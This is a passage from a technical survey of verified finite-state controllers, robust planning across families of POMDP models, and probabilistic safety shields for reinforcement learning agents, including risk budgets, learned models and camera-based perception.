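On most models, the SIG controller's value is within 5 percent of the recurrent policy's. Part of this gap may be unrelated to memory, since the extraction data came from a policy whose illegal actions had been masked, and Hudák and colleagues note that the masking slightly affected performance. The simulated values also contain some sampling error.

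Hudák and colleagues isolated the effect of limited memory in an experiment on a family of related models, which is harder for a controller to handle than a single model. The performance gap between the recurrent policy and the extracted controller grew as the policy improved. They then removed the layers that restrict the memory to a few nodes and trained the rest of the imitating network as before. This network performed as well as the original policy, so the gap came from the memory restriction and not from poor imitation.

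Controllers with more nodes take longer to verify. The induced Markov chain for network-5-10-8 has up to 351,000 states with a three-node controller and about 1.3 million with Alergia's 11-node controller. In the worst case, verification took six times as long with Alergia. SIG was significantly better than Alergia on the rocks, network and intercept models, and about equal on the others. SIG's results varied more on maze-10, where Alergia's controllers had 20 nodes.

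Such variation matters less than it would with simulated values. A user can extract several controllers, have Storm evaluate them all and keep the best. With simulated values, the controller that scores highest may have done so by chance.

### Learning a controller by querying a planner

Lexpop does not use the verification result to improve the controller for a single model. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes CPLUS, a method in which the model checker's findings guide the learning. The goal is to find a controller whose probability of never entering a bad state is above a threshold $\alpha$. CPLUS does not use deep learning.

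CPLUS adapts L*, a classic algorithm that learns an automaton by making queries. Alergia has to work with the data it gets, whereas L* can request the information it lacks. Bork and colleagues had used L* to copy a complete policy from Storm. CPLUS doesn't need a complete policy, because an online planner called DESPOT supplies actions on demand. Like POMCP, DESPOT searches a tree of sampled futures. CPLUS works as follows:

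1. The learner submits a history of observations and actions. DESPOT returns the action it considers best, and the program stores the answer.
2. The learner treats histories as the same memory node if the planner's answers after them have been identical so far. This gives a controller.
3. Storm computes the probability that the controller stays safe. If it exceeds $\alpha$, the program returns the controller.
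4. Otherwise, Storm returns a set of paths to bad states whose total probability is too high. The program looks for a point on these paths where the planner would have acted differently from the controller. It uses this point to split a node and builds a new controller.

In one example, a robot starts at the left edge of a grid four cells wide. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and the robot must stay on the grid with probability above 0.7. The first controller has one node and always goes right. Storm finds that four successful moves, which have probability 0.66, take the robot off the grid. DESPOT would have gone up on the fourth move. The next controller has four nodes. It goes right three times, then moves up and down between two safe cells. It keeps the robot on the grid with probability at least 0.729, so Storm accepts it.

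CPLUS returns only controllers that Storm has checked, so the guarantee holds regardless of the planner. The planner's quality determines whether CPLUS finds such a controller. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that CPLUS terminates with a correct controller if the planner's policy needs only finite memory and is safe enough with a small margin to spare. If the policy is not safe enough, CPLUS may report failure or run forever.

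They also prove that if any policy stays safe with a probability above $\alpha$, some finite-state controller does too, so it is enough to search for finite-state controllers. The proof uses the fact that an agent that stays safe forever will almost surely reach a belief from which it can avoid bad states with certainty. Finite memory is enough from that point on, so the controller has to follow the original policy for only a limited number of steps.

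DESPOT maximizes discounted rewards, so Chakraborty and colleagues give it a penalty of 1 for entering a bad state. This matches the safety problem only as the discount factor approaches 1, but they use 0.95. A failure after 50 steps then counts for 8 percent of an immediate one, so the planner may not do enough to avoid distant dangers.

The table shows some of the results, with a limit of 10 minutes per problem. The second version of CPLUS takes its actions from a policy that Storm computed in advance. In the hallway problem, the robot must go right 50 times and then down. In the card games, the agent draws cards from a deck and must work out which card is missing or duplicated. The last column gives the success probability that Storm's belief exploration reached on its own.

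| Problem | States | $\alpha$ | CPLUS with DESPOT | CPLUS with Storm | PAYNT | Storm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway 50 | 154 | 0.99 | 53 nodes, 139 s | 53 nodes, 23 s | none found | 1.00 |
| Missing card, 5 cards | 306 | 0.5 | 118 nodes, 45 s | 47 nodes, 16 s | none found | 0.85 |
| Duplicate card, 4 cards | 197 | 0.5 | 356 nodes, 225 s | 108 nodes, 184 s | none found | 0.56 |
| Duplicate card, 5 cards | 356 | 0.5 | none found | none found | none found | 0.51 |
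| Refuel 6, 8 | 270 | 0.5 | 3 nodes, 5 s | 3 nodes, 1.5 s | 1 node, 0.07 s | 0.72 |
| Rocks 4 | 332 | 0.5 | 12 nodes, 33 s | 26 nodes, 16 s | 1 node, 0.05 s | 1.00 |

CPLUS did well on tasks that required a lot of memory, where PAYNT's search became impractical. These problems also show that three nodes are not always enough, at least without randomness. Storm solved the hallway problem in a second with a randomized policy.

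The ranking was different on random grids with holes, where Storm's belief exploration found no useful policy and PAYNT found one-node controllers within a hundredth of a second. CPLUS met a threshold of 0.5 on all five grids 5 cells wide, but on only two of the five 10 cells wide and none of those 20 cells wide. In every published case where CPLUS succeeded, either PAYNT or Storm's belief exploration also reached the threshold. CPLUS's advantage over Storm in the card games is that its controllers are about 20 times smaller than the belief models Storm built. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend CPLUS as one method in a portfolio.

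All these models are more than a thousand times smaller than the largest one in Lexpop's tests, partly because L* handles large numbers of observations badly. Its table starts with a column for every observation and a row for every possible first observation. For evade-n17, which has 158,000 observations, the table would start with about 25 billion entries, compared with 474,000 queries for a three-node SIG controller. A trained recurrent policy could replace DESPOT in CPLUS if it always chose the same action after the same history, but Chakraborty and colleagues have not tried this. The table would also be just as large.

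## One controller for many possible models

A verified value holds only for the model that Storm analyzed. The real floor may be more slippery than the model assumes, or an obstacle may be somewhere else. If the designer can list the possible models, a model checker can evaluate a controller on each one and establish its worst-case performance. Finding a controller whose worst case is acceptable is harder.

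### The robust value

Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, call such a list a hidden-model POMDP. It is a finite family of models $M_1,\dots,M_n$ with the same states, actions and observations, but each model has its own transition function $T_i$ and reward function $R_i$. One of them is the true model from the first step to the last, and the agent does not know which. The robust value of a controller $\pi$ is its lowest verified value in the family:

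$$\mathcal{J}(\pi)=\min_{i} J_i(\pi)$$

The definition assigns no probabilities to the models. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study the same problem under another name and give the example of experts who disagree about how to protect an endangered bird. Assigning probabilities to their models would mean trusting some experts more than others. The experts must still measure rewards on the same scale, because otherwise the values compared in the minimum would not be comparable.

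Suppose a robot faces two doors. In model A, the left door leads to the exit and the right door to a trap. In model B, the two are swapped. The robot can listen at the doors any number of times, and each time it gets a hint that is right with probability 0.8.

| Controller | Memory nodes | Success in A | Success in B | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
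| Left or right at random | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Listen once and follow the hint | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Listen until one door is two hints ahead | 3 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The best controller for each model sends the agent straight through one door and always fails in the other model. Solving the models one at a time would never show that listening is useful, because an agent that knows its model learns nothing from a hint.

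The third row shows that choosing actions at random can help with several possible models, though it is never necessary in a single POMDP with unlimited memory. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example with two models and four actions. Choosing at random between the two models' best actions guarantees 0.5, while choosing at random between the other two guarantees 0.75, even though neither is the best action in either model.

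The true model stays fixed, whereas much of the earlier work on uncertain POMDPs lets the probabilities change at every step and vary independently for each state and action. Bovy and colleagues consider this too conservative for a finite list of models. In the two-door example, independence would allow a model in which both doors lead to the trap, so no controller could guarantee any success.

### How much harder a family is

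Brice and colleagues proved that finding the best policy for a family over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning roughly that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They pointed out that the problem for a single POMDP is already in the same class. Their proof relies on the fact that, for a family of $n$ models, the agent needs no more randomness than drawing one of at most $n$ deterministic policies at the start and following it to the end.

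Exact solutions are practical only for short tasks. The solver of Brice and colleagues took 13 minutes to handle 35 models with 574 states over five steps, and the longest task it solved within an hour had seven steps. An approximate method in the 2025 paper by Bovy and colleagues does not limit the number of steps, but it slows down as the family of models grows. On a 3×3 grid with rocks, it took about twice as long as solving the models separately when there were two of them, and 65 times as long when there were four.

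Restricting the search to finite-state controllers helps less for a family of models than for a single one. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study tasks with a limited number of steps and controllers whose rules may depend on the time step. For one POMDP and a given number of memory nodes, some deterministic controller is always optimal, so an algorithm can guess and check it, and the problem is NP-complete. For a family, the best controller may have to randomize, and its probabilities are unknown real numbers that multiply from step to step. The problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which puts it in a class between NP and PSPACE.

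Extra memory can make the search easier. If the agent receives no informative observations and has at least $n$ memory nodes, where $n$ is the number of models, the problem is NP-complete again, because the controller can pick one of $n$ action sequences at random and use its node to remember which. If the controller is only guaranteed a fixed fraction of $n$ nodes, the problem is back in the harder complexity class. With informative observations, $n$ nodes are not enough in general, because the task may need the memory for something else.

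### Following the gradient in the worst model

The method of Galesloot and colleagues, robust finite-memory policy gradients (RFPG), does not look for a guaranteed optimum. It starts from a random finite-state controller and repeats two steps until time runs out:

1. The tool PAYNT finds the model $\underline{M}$ in which the current controller has its lowest value. This value is the controller's robust value, and the program keeps the best controller so far.
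2. The program improves the controller in that model with ten gradient steps, each of the form $\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_{\underline{M}}(\pi_\theta)$.

The parameters $\theta$ are scores that a softmax turns into the controller's action and memory probabilities, so training adjusts both how the controller acts and what it remembers. RFPG computes the gradient exactly by solving linear equations over the induced Markov chain, whereas PPO estimates its gradient from sampled runs.

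Checking every model separately in step 1 would take too long for a large family. But most models in a family differ in only a few places, so the program merges the transitions they share. For example, in a grid with an obstacle in an unknown place, most moves have the same effect in every model. PAYNT then searches groups of models much as it searches groups of controllers. It discards a group if even a model that could switch between the group's members at every step would give a value no lower than the worst value already found. The final answer still concerns a single fixed model.

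A gradient step that improves the controller on the current worst model may make it worse on another, so the robust value can fall from one round to the next. The program therefore stores the best controller found so far and returns it instead of the last one.

Galesloot and colleagues illustrate the result with a small windy grid that has an obstacle in one of three places. The agent senses only whether the obstacle is in its current row. A controller optimized for one place hits the obstacle at least once on average in some other model. RFPG's controller uses two memory nodes to work out where the obstacle is, and hits it with probability at most 0.02 in every model.

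Two simpler approaches served as baselines for RFPG on larger problems. One solves models separately and keeps the controller with the best robust value. The other merges the models into a single POMDP that starts in each model with equal probability, which optimizes the average instead of the worst case. Both could handle only a sample of ten models. In one test, an 8×8 grid with five obstacles had about 12,000 possible layouts. The best separately computed controller had a robust value of −284 over the whole family, and the best controller from the merged POMDP had −230. RFPG reached −220 when it trained on the same ten models and −206 when it could choose from all the layouts.

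RFPG's advantage was greatest in the largest family, which has 131,000 variants of an electronic component that must save power. The best simpler approach achieved 64 percent of RFPG's value there. But in a family of 140 communication networks, merging ten models worked slightly better than RFPG.

### The robust version of Lexpop

Hudák and colleagues extended Lexpop to families by adding the same search for a worst model. PPO trains the recurrent network, the program extracts a finite-state controller, and PAYNT finds the model in which that controller does worst. This model goes into a buffer, and the network continues training on all the models in the buffer. PAYNT checks the controller against every model in the family, so the guarantee also covers models the network never trained on.

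The two-door example shows why a buffer is useful. A learner that trained only on the current worst model until it mastered that model would learn to go left in A, then unlearn this and go right in B, and keep alternating forever. RFPG can avoid these swings by taking small steps, because the updates toward left and right largely cancel while the updates from both models make listening more likely. Lexpop trains for longer between searches, so it must keep training on earlier models as well.

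Lexpop divides its 256 simulators among the models in the buffer so that each model gets 0.4 times as many as the one added after it. Once the buffer is long, the newest model gets about 154 simulators, the one before it 61 and the next 25. The seventh newest would get less than one, so the network practically stops training on a model after six further rounds, unless PAYNT selects it again.

Hudák and colleagues gave both methods one hour per family and ran each with ten random seeds. The table shows averages over the middle half of the runs, and higher values are better. The drone values are probabilities of success.

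| Family | States per model | Models | RFPG | Lexpop with Alergia | Lexpop with SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
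| moving_obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

RFPG did better on the two families with the smallest models, where exact gradients are quick to compute. Each gradient involves the complete state space, so RFPG has time for few updates on large models. Lexpop avoids this computation by using a simulator.

The two largest gaps, on drone-2-6-1 and moving_obstacles, may come partly from RFPG's lack of memory. RFPG could not finish even one round on these models with its usual controllers of up to four nodes, because of the computation needed for the gradients. Hudák and colleagues therefore limited it to a single node, while Lexpop's SIG controllers could have up to ten. The comparison on avoid-large is fairer because RFPG kept its usual limit. Lexpop's lead there is clear but much smaller, and RFPG's best run, at −166.14, was better than Lexpop's average.

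The experiments also provide more evidence about large models than about large families. Hudák and colleagues left out the family with 131,000 members because its models have no observation features. RFPG performed best on the largest family they tested, obstacles-8-5.

### Picking the training models at random

Training on randomly chosen members of the family is simpler than searching for the worst model, which takes time. Roboticists often do this and call it domain randomization. Galesloot and colleagues tried it with RFPG's gradient steps. On the 140 networks, it did almost as well as the full method, since a randomly chosen model has a fair chance of being useful. On the 131,000 electronic components, the controllers were much worse, and their robust value fluctuated widely during training.

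Hudák and colleagues found the same with Lexpop on drone-2-6-1. Random selection made the training unstable, and the network's average on its training models was far above the robust value of the extracted controller, whichever extraction method they used. Worst-case selection narrowed this gap and gave a much better controller. This makes sense because a robust value depends on the single worst model, which a random sample of a few dozen out of 3,200 will probably miss.

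### Why extraction loses more than on a single model

For most single models, three memory nodes were enough to preserve nearly all of the network's performance. For a family of models, the memory must track both the state and clues about which model is the true one. The two-door robot needs no memory in either model alone, but increasing its memory from one node to three raises its robust value from 0.8 to 0.94.

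The experiment without the memory restriction, described in the previous section, confirmed that limited memory caused the loss on avoid-large. The evidence for moving_obstacles is weaker because the published comparison sets the network's simulated average on its training models against the controller's worst value in the entire family, so even a perfect copy of the network could show a gap.

Hudák and colleagues responded by raising the limit from three nodes to ten for the three families whose models have the most states. The SIG controllers used all ten on drone-2-6-1, about nine on avoid-large and five on moving_obstacles. The SIG network also keeps what it learned from one round to the next, while Alergia starts from scratch each round. Hudák and colleagues credit this for SIG's more stable results on moving_obstacles, where its controllers were far better than Alergia's.

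### Infinite families

Sometimes the designer knows only that a probability lies in some range. A robust POMDP gives an interval for each uncertain probability, so it describes infinitely many models. Suppose the probability $p$ of slipping two cells in the corridor lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The two-node controller, which goes right once and then up, is safe for every value of $p$. The three-node controller, which goes right twice first, ends in the trap with probability $p^2$. It succeeds with probability 0.99 when $p = 0.1$ but 0.84 when $p = 0.4$, so its guaranteed success probability is 0.84.

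If no interval includes zero, every model in the family has the same possible transitions. A single shield based on belief supports then works for all of them. Guarantees about rewards and other probabilities require a new computation.

Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, extend the alternation between training and worst-case search to this setting. Their algorithm, rFSCNet, works as follows:

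1. For one model from the family, the program computes an approximate expert policy, using QMDP or a somewhat more accurate relative.
2. A recurrent network learns to imitate the expert, and the program groups the network's hidden vectors into clusters, which become the memory nodes of a controller.
3. The program computes the controller's worst-case expected cost over all the intervals.
4. It selects a model that is bad for this controller and returns to step 1.

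Step 3 solves the usual equations for a Markov chain, except that an opponent sets the probabilities within their intervals:

$$V(\langle s,n\rangle)=C^{\pi}(\langle s,n\rangle)+\max_{T}\sum_{\langle s',n'\rangle}T^{\pi}(\langle s',n'\rangle\mid\langle s,n\rangle)\,V(\langle s',n'\rangle)$$

Here $C^{\pi}$ is the immediate expected cost. The opponent may choose different probabilities for each pair of a state and a memory node, as if the floor became more slippery whenever the controller changed nodes. The resulting bound is valid but may be too pessimistic. The linear program in step 4 removes this freedom by using one set of probabilities for each state and action. This program is only a heuristic for finding a difficult training model, so an error in it cannot invalidate the guarantee.

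The tests compared rFSCNet with sequential convex programming, an optimization method that needs a fixed memory size in advance. On an aircraft-avoidance problem, rFSCNet's median cost was 103.3, compared with 116.0 for the better of two convex-programming controllers. No controller can get below 94.2, the cost for an agent that sees the full state. Convex programming did worse with more memory, probably because it had more variables to optimize and got stuck in poor solutions. Its three-node controller still beat rFSCNet on Intercept, where the agent has to gather information. Galesloot and colleagues suggest that the cause is QMDP's known weakness at such tasks.

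Training on the worst model was not always necessary in these tests. On Evade, some networks trained while ignoring the uncertainty did better than rFSCNet, and on Avoid, a network trained with every uncertain probability at its upper limit did slightly better. But the same shortcuts failed badly on other problems, and a user would not know in advance which one to trust. The models had up to about 13,000 states, far fewer than the largest in Lexpop's tests.

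More recent papers treat the uncertainty differently. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) treats the choice of probabilities as a game, for a broad class of temporal properties. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts from a finished policy, rather than from given intervals, and calculates how far the observation probabilities may deviate from the model before the policy becomes unacceptable. A similar calculation gives a limit for slips in the corridor. If a 5 percent risk of the trap is tolerable, the three-node controller is acceptable as long as the chance of slipping stays below about 0.22.

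## Probability limits, learned models and continuous observations

A model checker can check whether a finished controller keeps the risk of the trap below 5 percent. Enforcing such a limit with a shield is harder, because the shield has to allow or block each action before the agent's later actions are known. The shields described so far avoid this problem by allowing no risk. They also need a complete list of the possible transitions and a finite set of observations. In many real tasks, however, some risk is unavoidable, the model is learned from data, and the observations are camera images.

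### Why a shield cannot judge each action separately

Suppose an agent's total probability of reaching a bad state must be at most 0.10. It can choose a slow action with no risk or a fast one with a risk of 0.08. A shield that compares each action's risk with the limit separately allows the fast action. If the agent survives and chooses it again, the shield allows it again. The total risk of the two actions is $1-0.92^2=0.1536$, which exceeds the limit.

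Koenighofer and colleagues discuss three possible rules for such cases:

- Allow the fast action whenever the agent could still meet the limit by being careful from then on. This rule ignores past risks, so the agent can take the fast action at every step and break the limit.
- Allow it only if the risks already taken leave room for it. Shields of this kind tend to be strict and hard to compute.
- Never allow it. In other models, this rule can block every action even though safe policies exist.

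They prefer the first rule and usually apply it to a fixed number of steps, because even a tiny risk at each step makes an accident almost certain given unlimited time.

The number of steps a shield looks ahead can greatly affect both failures and reward. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested shields that follow the first rule with a limit of 5 percent. In one task, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps, and the more rewarding road is dangerous. Shields that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the dangerous road, and the trained policy failed in 40 percent of episodes. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it never failed. In another task, raising the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut failures from 47 to 1.5 percent, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

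### Two safe policies that are unsafe together

When the limit is zero, a maximal winning region exists, and a shield can allow every action that stays inside it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that limits between 0 and 1 do not always permit such a shield. For every such limit, it constructs a five-state model in which no shield can both keep all agents within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

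In their example, a coin flip sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a safe action and one that leads to a bad state, and the probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.5. An agent that takes the bad action in only one room fails with probability 0.5, which is acceptable, but an agent that takes it in both rooms always fails. Whether the shield should block the bad action in room 1 therefore depends on what the agent would have done in room 2, which that run never visits.

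When the probability limit is zero, each room must be safe whatever happens in the other, so the shield can check each room separately. If the limit is positive, the two sets of acceptable behavior cannot be merged into a larger one.

Heck and colleagues therefore examine weaker alternatives. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on the paths it did not take, so it never interferes with a safe policy but can let unsafe ones through. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths. It guarantees that the limit is met, but in the tests it was no more permissive than a zero-risk shield.

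Their best results came from shields that allow only some safe policies. In the two-room example, such a shield might allow the bad action in room 1 but not in room 2. The program starts with only the safest actions and adds choices from records of the agent's behavior. It keeps each addition only if the worst policy that the shield then allows still meets the limit. The program can also do this while the agent is learning, but it can update the shield only after an episode ends. If it did so during the episode, it would allow the bad action in whichever room the coin had picked, and the agent would always fail.

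The table shows results for agents that pursue reward without regard for safety. The step-by-step shield blocks any action that raises the smallest achievable risk by more than a fixed amount.

| Task | States | Limit | Risk without shield | Zero-risk shield: actions allowed | Step-by-step shield: risk, actions allowed | Shield from records: risk, actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 15 | 10% | 12.5% | 2% | 0%, 2% | 10%, 20% |
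| Power management | 797 | 5% | 47.9% | 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 5%, 85% |
| Drone delivery, small | 1,859 | 20% | 24.0% | 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20%, 66% |
| Drone delivery, large | 87,000 | 20% | 91.2% | 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20%, 74% |

The step-by-step shield was the best choice in the last row, but it exceeded the limit in two other rows. It offers no guarantee, so a user would have to measure the risk of each trained agent.

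### Adding the remaining risk to the state

Another solution makes the agent commit in advance to how it will divide its risk. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) pair each state $s$ with a budget $q$, the largest probability of failure still permitted from there. At each step, the agent chooses its action probabilities $\pi(a)$ and a new budget $q'(s')$ for every state that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

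$$\sum_{a}\pi(a)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,q'(s')\le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s')\ge\rho(s')$$

The first condition stops the average budget from rising. The second prevents the agent from accepting a budget it cannot keep to. Here, $\rho(s')$ is an upper bound on the smallest risk the agent can achieve from $s'$. A model checker computes this bound before training. For a bad state, $\rho$ is 1.

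These conditions guarantee the limit. The average budget starts at the overall limit and never rises. Every bad state has a budget of 1, so the probability of having reached one is at most the average budget, and therefore at most the limit.

In the first example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.10. The fast action uses 0.08, so the budget after surviving it satisfies $0.08+0.92\,q'=0.10$, which gives $q'\approx0.022$. This is too little for a second fast action, which also has a risk of 0.08, but the agent may still take it with probability 0.27.

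Budgets also solve the two-room problem. Before the coin flip, the agent has a budget of 0.5 and can assign a budget of 1 to one room and 0 to the other, or 0.5 to both. Every safe policy corresponds to some such division. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because the shields of Heck and colleagues depend only on what the agent does on the current path, whereas budgets contain information about the other paths.

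Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents with PPO under limits between 0.1 and 5 percent, and the agents stayed within them throughout training. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, even after they left out the coins, which don't affect safety. Learning was noticeably slower in a task where the direct route was too dangerous and the agent had to find a detour.

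A simpler method fixes the budget for each step in advance. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the budgets of all steps add up to at most $\varepsilon$, the total risk is at most $\varepsilon$, provided a backup policy meets this limit from the start. Such a schedule can leave some of the allowed risk unused. If it divides 0.10 into 0.05, 0.025 and so on, the agent can never take the fast action, although taking it once would be acceptable.

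### Risk limits when the state is hidden

A risk limit makes the transition probabilities matter again. In the corridor, moving right twice ends in the trap with probability 0.01 if the agent slips 10 percent of the time, and 0.16 if it slips 40 percent of the time. The belief support is the same in both cases, so a shield that uses only the support treats them the same.

The published budget theorem assumes that the agent sees the state, but the averaging argument also works for an agent that tracks its exact belief. The bound $\rho$ can come from any finite-state controller that a model checker has verified, since the minimum achievable risk is at most that controller's risk. With a limit of 0.01 and a 10 percent chance of slipping, the agent could move right twice. The second move would use up the budget, and the shield would then allow only "up". With a 40 percent chance of slipping,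 the shield would block the second move.

The main difficulty is that the number of beliefs has no upper limit, so planners work with bounds. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm, RAO*, that searches through beliefs, keeps bounds on the reward and risk of each plan, and returns the best policy that meets the risk limit. RAO* requires a known model and a search through possible futures, which takes a lot of computation for long tasks.

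Scarbro and Mangal avoid the search by starting with a shield designed for an agent that sees the state. At each step, their method permits an action only if this shield would allow it with probability at least $c$. If the actions the shield allows keep the agent in a safe set with probability at least $g$, the agent stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(cg)^H$. This guarantee weakens quickly as $H$ grows. With $c=0.95$ and $g=1$, it is 0.36 after 20 steps, and raising it to 0.95 would require a $c$ of about 0.997.

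A probability limit also treats all failures alike, so a minor scratch counts as much as a serious collision. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) instead uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst few percent of outcomes. The method changes only how a planner calculates the cost of each step, so it works with existing POMDP planners. But it penalizes the risk of each step separately, so it does not limit the probability of an accident over the whole run.

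### Transitions that the data do not show

Computing a zero-risk shield requires knowing every possible transition, but not the transition probabilities. Data alone cannot guarantee a complete list. For example, a transition with probability 0.001 has probability $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$ of never appearing in 1,000 trials. If the missing transition leads to a bad state, the shield may allow an action that it should block, and its guarantee no longer applies to the real system.

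More data can show that an unseen transition is rare, but not that it is impossible. If it never occurs in 1,000 trials, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for its probability runs from 0 to about 0.0037. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore has to assume either that someone supplies the correct list of possible transitions or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability.

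Even with the second assumption, the method needs a lot of data. If the minimum transition probability is 0.001, about 3,000 trials are enough to reveal one particular transition with probability 0.95. Finding all of 1,000 such transitions with the same probability, each from a different state-action pair, would take about 9,900 trials of each pair.

Once the list is settled, the method estimates an interval for each transition probability. It computes the bound $\rho$ using the worst-case values within the intervals, then builds a shield with risk budgets. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows meets the risk limit in the real system. The guarantee therefore involves two probabilities. For example, the data might produce correct intervals with probability 0.95, and when the intervals are correct, the agent fails with probability at most 0.01.

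Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared this with a shield built from the observed frequencies alone, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The simpler shield often broke the limit when it had a small or moderate number of samples. The shield with intervals stayed within the limit in every test, but earned less reward when data were scarce. In one version of Pac-Man, the intervals from small samples were so wide that the program couldn't build a shield.

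### Collecting the data safely

The samples in these experiments came from a simulator that could try any action in any state. A robot that learns in the real world must gather its data while it acts. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a related 2026 paper, avoids this by using only a fixed dataset from earlier runs. Its shield also does not account for past risk, so it does not enforce a limit on total risk.

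Brorholt and colleagues update the shield during training instead. They assume that the list of transitions is correct and re-estimate the probabilities every 1,000 episodes. A cautious shield blocks actions that have not been tried often enough, so the agent never collects the data that would show them to be safe. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield and choose a random action in 5 percent of steps.

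The final policies were usually much safer than those trained without a shield, but they did not always meet the limit. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, they failed in about 8 percent of episodes despite a limit of 5 percent. This can happen because the shield does not account for past risk and, when no action meets the limit, permits the actions closest to the safest one. The default method of estimating intervals also has no guarantee for a finite amount of data, although one of the alternatives does.

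Both methods count how often an action leads from one state to another, which requires observing the states. An agent in the corridor can record that it went right and is still in the corridor, but not which cell it left or entered. These guarantees therefore do not apply directly to POMDPs.

### Shields built on latent models

Deep reinforcement learning often uses a different kind of learned model, in which one network compresses each observation into a vector of numbers, called a latent state, and another predicts how an action will change this vector. A shield can simulate many possible futures in this model and block actions that lead to too many accidents. This works even when the agent receives images and nobody has defined a list of states.

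More simulations give a more precise estimate of the risk in the latent model, but they do not make the model more accurate. If the training data include no wet floors, the model may predict no slips in a million simulated runs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that shields based on learned latent representations generally have no guarantees for finite data. Heck and colleagues suggest that their shields could be combined with learned models if someone could prove how accurate those models are.

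*ProSh* (2025) comes closer to a guarantee without a known model. It gives the agent a risk budget and uses a learned estimate of a backup policy's future cost to decide which actions stay within that budget. The guarantee is approximate and depends on the error of that estimate. It applies to the expected discounted cost, in which later accidents count for less, not to the probability of an accident.

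### What changes with a camera

A finite-state controller needs a table entry for every combination of memory node and observation, which is impossible when the observations are camera images. Even a small 84-by-84-pixel image with 256 shades of gray has about $10^{17{,}000}$ possible values, and the agent may never see exactly the same image twice.

Belief supports fail for another reason, which is that an image rarely rules out a state completely. Noise or glare could make almost any scene look like another. If every state could produce every image, however improbably, the support would never shrink after an observation. It would soon contain every state the agent could have reached, including those with a probability of one in a billion.

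The main approaches all use a neural network to turn the sensor data into a finite representation. They differ in their assumptions about the network's errors.

### Including the perception network in the model

*Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) treats the network as part of the POMDP. The state is continuous, for example a vehicle's exact position, but the network outputs one of finitely many observations. The method divides the continuous space into polyhedra (regions with flat sides) and stores lists with one value for each region. The value of a belief is the highest average that any list gives under that belief. The paper's algorithm, NS-HSVI, computes lower and upper bounds on the best achievable value.

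These bounds account for the network's actual errors because the algorithm analyzes the network itself. But the model must specify exactly what the network receives in each state. This is realistic if the input is a position or a few distances. For a camera, the model would have to describe mathematically how every scene, in any lighting, turns into pixels. Scarbro and Mangal consider this relationship extremely difficult to model, so they leave the images out.

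### Replacing the network with a table of errors

Scarbro and Mangal represent the camera and the network together by the probabilities $Z(o\mid s)$ that the network outputs label $o$ when the true state is $s$. They estimate these probabilities by running the network on images whose true state is known and counting how often it outputs each label for each state. The result is a finite abstraction, a small POMDP whose observations are the network's labels.

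A confidence interval for each probability determines which beliefs the shield has to track. In one of their examples, an agent is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise in state 2. The network outputs a label that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the worst case, the new probability of state 1 is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}\approx0.54,$$

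and in the best case it is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the threshold is 0.6, the shield blocks it. A shield that used a single estimate in the middle of this range would have allowed it.

The guarantee of $(cg)^H$ holds with a chosen confidence in the data. The proof assumes that the transition probabilities are exact and that the network's true error rates lie within the intervals. The rates may differ from state to state, so the guarantee still holds if a change of policy makes the agent visit difficult states more often. It does not apply in fog if all the test images came from sunny days.

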